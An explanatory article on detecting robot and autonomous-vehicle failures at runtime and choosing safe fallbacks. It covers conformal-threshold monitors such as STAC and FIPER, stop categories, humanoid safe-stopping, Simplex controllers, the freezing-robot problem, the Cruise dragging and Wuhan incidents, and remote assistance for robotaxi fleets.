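STAC's threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past examples to set a limit with a known error rate. Engineers first choose the highest false-alarm rate they will accept, δ. They then collect *n* successful runs, record the highest score in each, and sort these scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score at position

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

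where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 49 successful runs and a 10% target, *k* = 50 × 0.9 = 45, so the threshold is the 45th smallest score.

If the robot makes one more successful run under the same conditions, there are 50 runs in total, and the new run's score is equally likely to hold any rank among them. The new run causes a false alarm only if its score is among the five highest, and the chance of that is 5 in 50, or 10%. This calculation doesn't require knowing how the scores are distributed.

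The 10% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 49 runs that the engineers might have collected. Any one set may contain unusually low scores, which would make the threshold too strict. About one set in eight would give a false-alarm rate above 15%.

Small sets also limit how low the target false-alarm rate can go. With ten runs of the chair task, the lowest rate the formula can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%, which engineers get by using the highest of the ten scores. The formula can't guarantee a 5% rate because that would require an 11th score.

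The method does not limit how many failures the monitor can miss. It is calibrated only on successful runs, which give no information about how high the scores go when the robot fails. If failures produce ordinary scores, the monitor could miss all of them and still meet its false-alarm target. Agia points out that a guarantee on detection would also require data from failed runs.

The limit on false alarms also holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs. If a hospital repaints a corridor or buys taller beds, a robot's scores may rise even though it still works properly, and the 10% limit no longer applies. This is a serious weakness in a monitor meant to handle unfamiliar conditions.

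### FIPER

FIPER, a monitor from Römer and colleagues, is meant to distinguish harmless novelty from real problems by combining two scores. One uses random network distillation to measure how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. The other measures how widely the policy's plans vary at a given moment.

To compute the second score, FIPER samples between 30 and 256 plans from the same observation. For each step in the plan, it divides the space around the arm into small cells and counts how many plans put the hand in each cell. If a share *p* of the plans falls into a given cell, the *entropy* for that step is

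*E* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

summed over all the cells, and the score is the sum of the entropies over all the steps in the plan.

Entropy works better here than a measure of how far apart the plans are. Suppose half of 32 plans go left around a cup and half go right, with each group in a single cell. The two groups may be far apart, but the entropy is only 1 bit, because the policy has two clear options. If the plans spread evenly over 16 cells, the entropy is 4 bits, even if those cells are close together. That scatter suggests that the policy has no clear way to proceed.

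FIPER scores how unfamiliar the robot's observations are and how inconsistent its plans are. It adds up each score over a sliding window of recent moments and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds. The robot can therefore carry on if it sees something unfamiliar but still produces consistent plans, or if its plans are briefly inconsistent in a familiar scene.

The researchers tested FIPER on five tasks. Simulated robots sorted blocks, stacked blocks and pushed a T-shaped block, while real robots folded a rope and pushed a chair. FIPER learned from 50 successful runs of each simulated task and ten of each real one. The researchers then tested it on 1,500 simulated runs and 40 real ones, many with changed objects or positions.

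They also compared requiring both scores with requiring either one, and tried three kinds of threshold. Two were conformal, one constant and the other a band that varies during a run. The third also varies but is set separately for each moment, so the conformal guarantee does not cover it. The table shows averages over the five tasks, with time to alarm given as a share of the longest permitted run.

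| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms among successes | Time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Varying, no guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores | Conformal constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either score | Varying, no guarantee | 100% | 95% | 2% |
| Either score | Conformal band | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Either score | Conformal constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |

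In its main result, FIPER detects 91% of failures but also raises false alarms in about a third of successful runs, and the guarantee does not cover the threshold used. Raising an alarm on either score alone catches nearly all failures early, but at the most sensitive setting it interrupts 95% of successful runs. Römer and colleagues suggest that using either score may still be better where failures could directly endanger people or damage expensive objects, but this makes sense only if stopping the robot is safe.

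The conformal thresholds gave more false alarms in these tests than their targets allowed. The researchers averaged their results over targets from 1% to 10%, so the average limit was 5.5%, but 13% or 16% of successful runs had false alarms even when an alarm required both scores. This is probably mainly because many runs took place under changed conditions, where the limit does not apply. The researchers also used the same successful runs to train the novelty score and to set the thresholds, while a strict guarantee would require separate runs.

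FIPER still did better than the methods it was compared with. Its average accuracy, which gives equal weight to failures and successes, was 78%, against 68% for STAC and 69% for FAIL-Detect, another method from 2025. FAIL-Detect learns which embeddings are typical of successful runs and scores new ones by how unlikely they are, without using the policy's plans. On the chair task alone, FAIL-Detect reached 92% and FIPER 96%.

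STAC detected only 9% of failures on the block-sorting task, which is surprising after its success in Agia's tests. Römer and colleagues explain that when a policy settles on one of several good options, its plans can change sharply even though nothing is wrong. These jumps also occur in successful calibration runs, which probably pushes STAC's threshold too high. But the comparison used a sliding window instead of STAC's usual running total, so it did not test Agia's method exactly as he designed it.

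The researchers chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its results on these same five tasks, so all the figures may somewhat overstate performance. The tests also covered only short tasks, performed by policies each trained for a single job, so they provide little evidence of how such a monitor would perform over months of work on a robotaxi or in a hospital corridor.

### Why most alarms would be false

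Failures were common in these experiments because the researchers wanted to study them. In the simulated tasks with changed conditions, the policies failed in 43% to 71% of runs. A robot that failed this often would never go into service, and when failures are rare, even a good monitor gives mostly false alarms.

Suppose a delivery robot makes 10,000 runs, and ten would end in failure. Its monitor detects 91% of failures and gives a false alarm in 5% of successful runs, much lower than FIPER's 35%.

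| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 10 | about 9 |
| Successful runs | 9,990 | about 500 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 509 |

Fewer than 2% of the alarms are real, so if each alarm stops the robot, about 500 of the 509 stops are needless, and the monitor still misses one failure. The same monitor would look excellent in a laboratory test where half of the runs fail, because about 95% of its alarms would be real.

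Improving the robot's policy increases the share of alarms that are false. If engineers improve the robot until only one run in 10,000 fails, the monitor still gives about 500 false alarms in those 10,000 runs but has at most one real failure to catch. Staff could reasonably see the monitor as a nuisance, even though it would be working as well as before.

The monitor may still be worth having. If the robot carries laundry and each stop delays it by 30 seconds, 500 stops add up to about four hours, which may be acceptable if it prevents nine collisions with patients.

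### Ways to reduce needless stops

Römer and colleagues found that judging a run from a single moment flagged most successful runs as failures. Adding up scores over a sliding window greatly reduced these false alarms and delayed detection only slightly.

Engineers can also make the threshold stricter. For half of the alarms in the example to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%. To guarantee that rate with a conformal threshold, they would need about 1,100 successful calibration runs, and new runs whenever conditions changed much. A stricter threshold would also miss more failures, as happened in FIPER's tests.

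Data from real failures would help engineers choose a threshold by letting them measure what the monitor misses. But as Römer and colleagues point out, causing failures on purpose can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and robots can fail in too many ways for anyone to collect examples of them all. Operators could save data from every failure in service, though a reliable robot would rarely fail.

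An alarm could slow the robot down instead of stopping it, or send pictures to a person who decides whether anything is wrong. If that person spends two minutes on each alarm, the 509 alarms in the example, nine of which signal real failures, take about 17 hours to review. Someone who has dismissed 50 false alarms in a row may also look less carefully at the next one.

A slower but more accurate monitor could check each alarm first. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real alarms and rejects 90% of the false ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the original monitor. About eight real alarms and 50 false ones would remain, but the system would miss roughly one more failure. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because both monitors may misjudge the same scenes.

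The check also takes time. A delivery robot in an empty corridor can slow down and wait 14 seconds for a vision-language model to answer. Uber's one-second pause before braking was also a check of this kind, and in Tempe it used up most of the 1.2 seconds left before the crash.

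## What the robot does once it detects a problem

After an alarm, a robot needs a response that its designers have prepared, which engineers call a *fallback*. The simplest fallback is to stop. How safely a robot can stop depends on which parts have to keep working while it does.

### Stopping a machine

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The table follows the summary in *Stop Categories*, which Universal Robots wrote for users of its robot arms.

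| Category | How the machine stops | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off immediately | Off |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the power goes off | Off |
| 2 | The machine stops under control | On |

A Category 0 stop cuts the power, which lets the arm's spring-loaded brakes close even if its software has crashed, although the arm may swing off its planned path before they hold it. A Category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path, but the motors, sensors and software all have to work for perhaps another half a second. Designers often add a timer that cuts the power if the arm is still moving after a set time. This turns a failed Category 1 stop into a Category 0 stop, which works well for any machine that is harmless without power.

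### Why a humanoid can't simply switch off

A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly correcting its balance, so if it loses power while walking, it falls. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap", because the usual machine standards assume that switching a machine off makes it safe. Locking the joints may not help either. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) warns that engineers must assume a locked pose is unstable. It puts the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg, heavy enough to trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath.

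A safeguard can itself make a robot fall. Digit, Agility Robotics' two-legged warehouse robot, once used a safety controller that sat outside the robot. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, Digit would fall if it had trouble communicating with this controller. The company later put a safety computer on the robot and added a Category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled stop before its power goes off or when it loses communication.

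Ding and colleagues at Siemens tried to find out how much of a humanoid's emergency stop could be certified with existing methods. They set up a small work cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid carried cubes between two stations. If anyone crossed a light beam or pressed the stop button, a safety computer sent the robot a radio signal to halt and stay standing. If the radio link failed, the robot was also supposed to stand still.

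Everything up to the radio signal uses parts with known failure rates. In a Siemens reference design of the same kind, the sensing and the decision together fail dangerously about 6 × 10⁻⁹ times an hour, or once in roughly 19,000 years. That design then cuts the power with two switches, which also have known failure rates. The humanoid instead needs its balancing software, which runs on a computer that nobody has certified for safety, so Ding and colleagues give no failure rate for the robot's half of the chain. They tentatively compare the standing halt to a Category 1 stop, but it leaves the power on afterwards, which looks closer to Category 2.

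A robot can't stop upright from some states, such as being in mid-air or running fast. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a controller to stop a G1 humanoid and two neural networks to assess whether stopping would work. One network estimates the probability of a successful stop, and the other scores how close the robot is to falling, using its height, tilt and speed. The robot attempts to stop only if the outputs of both networks have supported stopping over several recent moments. Otherwise, it switches its joints to a damping mode and goes to the ground.

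In simulation, the stopping controller brought the robot to a stable stand from 96.4% of 179,650 starting poses taken from recordings of human movement. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s and dropped somewhere between 2 and 3 m/s. In a harder test, the researchers triggered the stop near the most dangerous moment of 59 recorded movements, ten times each. The controller failed in nine of 510 attempts on the 51 movements that the second network scored as easiest, and in all 30 attempts on the three it scored as hardest.

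The two networks rarely approve a stop that would end in a fall. Long and colleagues report that the networks wrongly approve 3.89% of the impossible stops, and that 99.78% of the stops they approve succeed. If both figures describe the same 179,650 runs, the networks approved only about 113,000 stops, although about 173,000 would have worked. The robot would then have let itself fall in some 60,000 cases where it could have stayed upright, and a falling humanoid can weigh 35 kilograms or more.

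No finished standard covers how makers should handle this. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, but it was still a committee draft in June 2026. It will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not apply to a humanoid in a hospital lobby. Prather and Keller also doubt that the usual measure, dangerous failures per hour, suits balance. Even when every part works, whether a robot recovers from a stumble depends on what it was doing and what it was standing on.

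### Where a car can stop

A robotaxi stays upright without power, but it may have to keep driving to reach a safe place, as in the motorway example. Its designers have roughly four options, each of which requires more of the car to be working than the one before. The durations are illustrative.

| Option | What has to keep working | For how long | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brakes, and enough steering and sensing to follow the lane | 5 to 10 seconds | Being hit from behind, blocking traffic |
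| Pull over | Also sensing to the side and behind | About 30 seconds | Hitting something while changing lanes |
| Leave the road | Almost everything, though at lower speed | Several minutes | Meeting a situation the damaged car can't handle |
| Continue with reduced ability | Everything needed for the rest of the trip | Up to an hour | A second fault |

The 2021 edition of SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation, defines a *minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At Level 3, a person in the car must be ready to take over, while a Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself. It can do this by stopping in its lane, moving out of traffic or driving back to a depot. J3016 only supplies definitions, and this one concerns crash risk, so a car that stops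 in a bus lane with its hazard lights on may satisfy it even if it is blocking buses.

UN Regulation 157 is binding in the countries that apply it, but it covers cars with a driver. The car keeps itself in its lane on a motorway and alerts the driver when they need to take over. If the driver hasn't responded after ten seconds, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². A severe fault can make it start slowing at once. The first version, adopted in 2020, had the car stop in its lane. A later amendment also allows it to change lanes as it slows, and raises the top speed to 130 km/h.

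At that speed (36.1 m/s), the car travels 361 metres during the ten seconds. Braking then takes 36.1²/(2 × 4) = 163 metres, so the car covers more than half a kilometre between the request for help and the stop. Its steering, brakes and sensors have to keep working until then, even if a fault in one of them caused the request. The UN forum behind this regulation has also drafted one for cars with no driver and scheduled a vote on it for June 2026.

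A longer fallback needs more backup equipment, but the extra time adds little to the chance that this equipment fails. The backup brake controller from the earlier example develops a dangerous fault at a rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour, so the chance that it breaks during a five-minute drive to a car park is about 8 × 10⁻⁸. The chance that it was already broken without anyone knowing was 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, more than 5,000 times as high. If the backup works at the start of the manoeuvre, it will almost certainly last to the end, so checking it just before the car relies on it reduces the risk of backup failure far more than shortening the route.

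The harder part is giving the backup enough ability. A simple computer with one radar can keep a car in its lane while it brakes, but crossing two lanes to a hard shoulder requires sensors on every side and software that can judge gaps in traffic. A backup that can do all this is a second self-driving system, and it may share bugs with the first.

### A simple controller in reserve

Designers often can't prove that a complex controller is safe, especially if it is a learned policy. The *Simplex architecture* lets them use one anyway by pairing it with a simple controller that they can verify. A decision module monitors the robot and switches to the simple controller before it is too late for that controller to keep the robot safe. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the architecture and gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the same idea, since its flight computers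 have a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's.

Suppose a learned policy drives a delivery robot down a corridor at 1.5 m/s, and a simple controller only brakes, at 1 m/s². The decision module runs every 0.1 seconds. Each time, it has to allow for the worst the policy could do before the next check, which here is to accelerate at 1 m/s² towards the nearest obstacle. The robot would then travel 0.155 metres and reach 1.6 m/s, from which it needs 1.6²/2 = 1.28 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch to the braking controller when an obstacle is within about 1.44 metres.

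As long as the robot measures distances correctly and its brakes work, the learned policy can't drive it into a wall. The proof doesn't depend on what the policy learned, so engineers can retrain the policy every week without repeating the proof. This guarantee is stronger than an out-of-distribution monitor's because the module doesn't have to detect that a situation is unusual.

Keeping this promise around people would make the robot brake often when it doesn't need to. If a pedestrian is walking towards the robot at 1.3 m/s, the module also has to allow for the 2.2 metres they would cover in the 1.7 seconds before the robot stops. It would then brake for anyone who came within 3.6 metres, although nearly all of them would have stepped aside. A designer can assume that people slow down or swerve, but then the proof holds only for people who do. The module also would not have helped with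 an object that the sensors missed.

For humanoids, engineers have to learn from data the region in which the simple controller still works, because they can't calculate it as they can a braking distance. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls this region the "safe-stoppable envelope", the set of states from which a fixed stopping controller can reliably bring the robot to a stable end state. A neural network learns the envelope's boundary, and the robot has to stay inside it at all times because someone could press the stop button at any moment. Ding and colleagues object that such learned monitors produce a probability, which existing certification methods don't accept as a guarantee.

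### Planning so that a fallback stays within reach

The decision module in Simplex steps in when the complex controller has used up nearly all the room for error. A planner can instead account for the fallback in every movement it plans. For example, a car that plans this way doesn't drive onto a narrow bridge until it can see space to stop on the other side.

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, use such a planner to give a language model time to answer. Their system, AESOP, flies a delivery drone that can land at its destination, in a car park or in an open field. Ten times a second, the planner works out a path to the destination and a recovery path to each fallback site the drone can still reach. All of these paths begin with the same movement, so the drone can make it without ruling out any of the recovery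 paths. The recovery paths also stay identical to one another for the first *K* time steps, which is the longest the language model should need to answer.

An out-of-distribution monitor built on a small language model takes a fraction of a second to compare the drone's surroundings with those of earlier, uneventful flights. If the surroundings look unusual, the drone starts along the stretch shared by the recovery paths to its possible landing sites, while a larger language model decides whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, where the drone should land. In practice, the drone slows down and descends, because moving fast would put one of the sites out of reach.

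The researchers simulated 500 scenarios with this drone and counted how often it reached the site that the language model had chosen.

| Planner | Reached the chosen site |
|---|---|
| Plans a recovery only after detecting danger | 15% |
| Keeps recovery paths available but ignores the model's delay | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

Keeping a fallback available was of little use unless the planner allowed for the time it took to choose one. The 100% result depends on that time staying within a known limit, which the simulation assumed was at most 1.5 seconds. When the researchers queried GPT-4 from the drone's onboard computer and let it reason step by step, its answer took 18.9 seconds on average. At its typical speed of 2.5 m/s, the drone would travel 3.75 metres in 1.5 seconds but about 47 metres in 18.9 seconds. A car in moving traffic can't pause for that long the way a hovering drone can.

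A robot can also reach its chosen site when the choice was wrong. Sinha and colleagues tested the choice separately, using written descriptions of unusual scenes that an air taxi might encounter. Some scenes were hazardous and others were only odd, such as another aircraft on a known flight path.

| Model | Chose a fallback in hazardous scenes | Chose a fallback in harmless scenes | Average time to answer |
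|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, with reasoning | 82% | 28% | 3.1 s |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 65% | 6% | Not reported |
| GPT-4, with reasoning | 89% | 10% | 18.9 s |

Even the best of these models would have let the air taxi carry on in about one hazardous scene in nine. These models are old, and current ones would probably do better. The more fundamental limit is that the model chooses from a list, and every option on the list could be bad, for example if the car park is full of people and the field is on fire.

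*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a later system from the same research group that deals with part of this problem. While the robot is operating normally, slow models identify possible fallback sites and likely dangers. When an alarm comes, the robot plans a route to one of these sites and avoids areas that resemble those dangers. It no longer has to wait for a slow model to respond after the alarm, but the models must have identified the right kind of danger beforehand.

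### The freezing robot problem

A robot can also stall without a fault or an alarm because its planner finds no path that meets its safety rules. Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described this *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). *TASC* (2026) explains that in a dense crowd, a planner that doesn't account for people making room treats every path forward as unsafe, so the robot freezes or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

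One person can be enough. Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide is driving along a corridor 3 metres wide, and a pedestrian, treated as a point, is walking towards it down the middle. The planner can't be sure how far the pedestrian will drift sideways, so the standard deviation of the predicted position grows with time *t* in seconds as 0.3√*t* metres. The planner keeps the robot out of a band of two standard deviations on each side, where the pedestrian will be about 95% of the time. The free space between the band and each wall is

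1.5 − 2 × 0.3√*t* = 1.5 − 0.6√*t* metres.

The robot fits as long as this width is at least 0.6 metres, which means √*t* ≤ 1.5, so both gaps are closed after 2.25 seconds. In that time, a robot moving at 1 m/s and a pedestrian moving at 1.3 m/s cover 5.2 metres between them. The planner therefore finds no way past anyone more than 5.2 metres away, even though each gap is now 0.9 metres wider than the robot.

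If the planner keeps updating its prediction as the pedestrian approaches, a gap will reappear, because it no longer has to predict so far ahead. But a planner that requires a complete safe path before moving will keep the robot where it is. With two people side by side, each a metre from the nearest wall, the outer gaps close after 0.44 seconds and the gap between them closes after 0.11 seconds.

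An engineer could narrow the band to one standard deviation, which would keep the gaps open for nine seconds. The pedestrian would then be outside the band about a third of the time, so the robot would freeze less but have more close encounters.

More accurate predictions would help in the corridor, but Trautman and Krause argued that accuracy alone can't solve the problem in general. If five people walk abreast half a metre apart, there is no gap for the robot, even with perfect predictions of where each person will be. A person gets through such a group because the others move aside. Trautman and Krause therefore proposed predicting the robot's path and the people's paths together, so that the plan accounts for how people respond to the robot. If the plan can include the pedestrian in the corridor moving just 0.3 metres to one side, the gap on the other side stays open for 4 seconds instead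 of 2.25.

Trautman, Krause and two colleagues later tested this in a university cafeteria and reported the results in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2015). Over 488 runs, a planner that did not account for people cooperating with the robot behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner, which did about as well as a human driving the robot by remote control.

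Others have since tried to train robots to cooperate with pedestrians. In *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018) used a policy that learned by trial and error to move among people who also adjust their paths. Crowds can hide the walls that a robot uses to find its position, so their robot also heads for places with distinctive features when it gets lost. In *HiCrowd*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the robot join and follow a group of people going its way, which reduced freezing in tests on recorded and simulated crowds.

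Such tests can make a robot look better or worse than it is. People in a recording walk where they originally walked, so they never make room for the robot, while simulated people make room in whatever way their programmer chose. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) adds that many demonstrations don't report results for crowds denser than those the robot met in development, so it's unclear how the robot would behave in them. A robot that has learned to expect people to step aside may also meet someone who can't, such as a person using a walking frame.

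### The Cruise dragging

Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but it made an accident worse in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard but also hit her, and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

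In January 2024, the law firm Quinn Emanuel published an investigation that Cruise had commissioned, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to Exponent, the car's software detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The designers had chosen to have the car pull out of traffic after that kind of collision. A camera on the car's left side captured the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software did not identify or track them. The car stopped for good only when one of its rear wheels turned in an unexpected way and the software registered a possible fault there.

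The software was right to raise an alarm, but its response was harmful. The planner looked for a clear path to the kerb and found one, because its model of the street did not include the person under the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out more. A driver can also get out and look under the car.

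In November 2023, Cruise filed a recall with the US road safety regulator for the software in 950 cars. According to the filing, the car might try to pull over when it should stay put, particularly after hitting a pedestrian who is low on the ground in its path. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The new software keeps the car where it is in such cases. It probably also leaves a few more cars stopped in the road after collisions in which nobody is underneath, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

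By then, California's motor vehicle department had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, according to the department, the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis created a hazard in Wuhan when they began stopping in the middle of the city's roads. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters reported that at least 100 cars had stopped, citing a traffic officer in a video. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Local media said some spent nearly two hours inside. Police reported no injuries.

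The police blamed a "system failure". Lost communication is one reported cause, but neither the government nor Baidu had publicly explained the outage by late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether the cars broke down or followed a rule to stop.

Either way, so many cars stopping at once points to a common cause. In a fleet of 1,000 cars where each independently stalls for 20 minutes once a month, fewer than one car is out of action at any moment on average, so a small recovery team can cope. A designer considering one car at a time could reasonably call stopping in the lane a tolerable last resort. But if a server or mobile network failure can stop 100 cars within minutes, the same team needs hours to reach them all, and the cars may block each other's way out.

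China's government reacted by freezing the industry's growth, even for companies whose cars had not stopped. Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), published on 29 April, says that companies could no longer add robotaxis to their fleets, start pilot projects or expand to new cities, and that Baidu's service in Wuhan was suspended. Bloomberg's information came from unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it at the time.

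The Star reports that some cities gradually began issuing permits again after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June. One of the first permits went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Since early July, people in Wuhan have posted pictures of Apollo Go cars back on the streets, some with safety drivers inside. The government is drafting national rules for highly automated driving.

Any rule on lost communication has to specify how far a car may drive without a connection. A Level 4 car steers and brakes with its own computers, so losing the network doesn't make the next few hundred metres more dangerous. But the car can't get remote help if it gets stuck, and its operator can't tell it about a closed road. If every car had to stop immediately, each network failure would block streets across the city. If each car instead drove to the nearest legal parking space, 100 cars would need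 100 spaces, and some would probably run into situations on the way that they couldn't handle without help.

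## Asking a remote human for help

When a robotaxi's software can't work out what to do, it can send a question to a person in an office, perhaps on another continent. In *remote assistance*, this person gives advice while the vehicle still controls its own movements. A good answer can prevent a mistake the software was about to make silently, or get a stopped car moving again. Some cars stand still until the answer arrives, so a delay can cause a stall.

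Much of the public detail about this work comes from letters that seven US companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026, after he asked them how their remote staff operate.

### From question to answer

The vehicle's software triggers a request for help. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of a trigger for Aurora's driverless trucks. In a letter that Markey's office published in the same file, Waymo says its cars send requests in ambiguous situations where more context might help, including some in which they could confidently proceed.

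The trigger for a help request works like a runtime monitor and can miss problems in the same way. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis because they handled closed freeway lanes and intersections where people were directing traffic poorly. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes one car that tried to drive past a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave across all the lanes to hold traffic back. A remote assistant can't help with a roadblock if the software treats it as ordinary slow traffic and never sends a question.

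When a Waymo car requests help, the system assigns the request to any free agent with the right certification. The agent returns to a common pool afterwards, so nobody watches a particular car. Tesla's staff also connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them a request. Zoox's staff monitor the fleet but give advice only when a car requests it.

Motional's cars send remote agents a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agents can use the car's outside cameras and sensors, but they can't see or hear inside the cabin. Zoox's staff can access the car's sensor data, including sound, and the software's planned next action.

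The human can give only certain kinds of answer. At Waymo, the human might report whether the cabin is empty or clean, or provide a path around an obstacle. A Motional agent can approve the car's plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's agents can approve manoeuvres that go beyond the car's normal driving rules.

The vehicle's software then checks the advice against the vehicle's current surroundings and can delay or reject it. In its letter, Waymo mentions a car that waited until the road was clear before moving because a cyclist was about to enter the suggested route.

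Companies differ in what their vehicles do while they wait. Waymo told Markey that its cars keep making their own driving decisions, that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the software settles the vast majority of its questions before the agent replies. But Waymo (2026), a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services, says a car that has asked for confirmation at a dark traffic light waits until an agent responds. Motional's cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly when they ask for help. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway.

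### Advice and remote driving

In *remote driving*, a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle. According to Tesla's letter, its staff can do this as a last resort. They first try other commands, such as a short nudge forwards or backwards. If those fail, they can take over a car that is stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph, which avoids waiting for someone to come and move it.

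Waymo says it does not use remote driving, although one of its tools comes close to it. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph and fixed steering angles until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used this tool outside training.

A remote driver needs up-to-date pictures, so *latency*, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the human, is critical. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 4.2 metres at 50 km/h, or 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 mph. According to the report, no research has established how much latency would make remote *assistance* dangerous.

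The table combines the companies' letters with figures they later gave Markey's office.

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way latency |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not given |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | 100 to 140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 ms to the human, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured advice | 200 ms |
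| Tesla | Give advice, nudge the car, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | Median 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | At worst 333 ms |

An exchange with a Waymo agent abroad takes an extra 0.2 seconds, 100 milliseconds each way. That delay matters little if the agent needs several seconds to understand the scene. Wherever the agent is, a light can change or a child can step off the kerb in those seconds, so the car still has to check its surroundings before it moves.

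### How many people support a fleet

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. About half the agents were in Arizona and Michigan, and half were in two cities in the Philippines. The fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty. A separate group of senior staff, all in the United States, deals with collisions, police and towing, though Waymo's letter counts them among its remote assistance agents. The fleet has grown since then, so the ratio of agents to cars may have changed.

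One agent can support 43 cars only if most of them rarely need help, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles receive it. Waymo says requests per mile have fallen as its software has improved. Motional says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting around these obstacles, but it doesn't show that they request help less often overall, because other kinds of requests may have become more common.

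Motional's record also comes mostly from cars with a person on board. It began carrying Uber customers in Las Vegas without safety drivers in December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. A safety driver can move a car when a remote answer is late, so prompt answers matter more without one.

Average workload is also a poor guide to how many staff a company needs, because an event such as a power cut can make hundreds of cars send the same request at once.

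### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the car also asks a remote agent to confirm that it can proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts.

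They also caused few problems in the first hours of this one, according to Waymo's regulatory filing. The company began calling some cars back at about 3 p.m., but only because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to rise far above their usual level. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to park its cars or return them to the depot. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

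California's regulator defines a *stoppage event* as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside assistance. Waymo's fleet had 1,593 of these in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. People retrieved the other cars.

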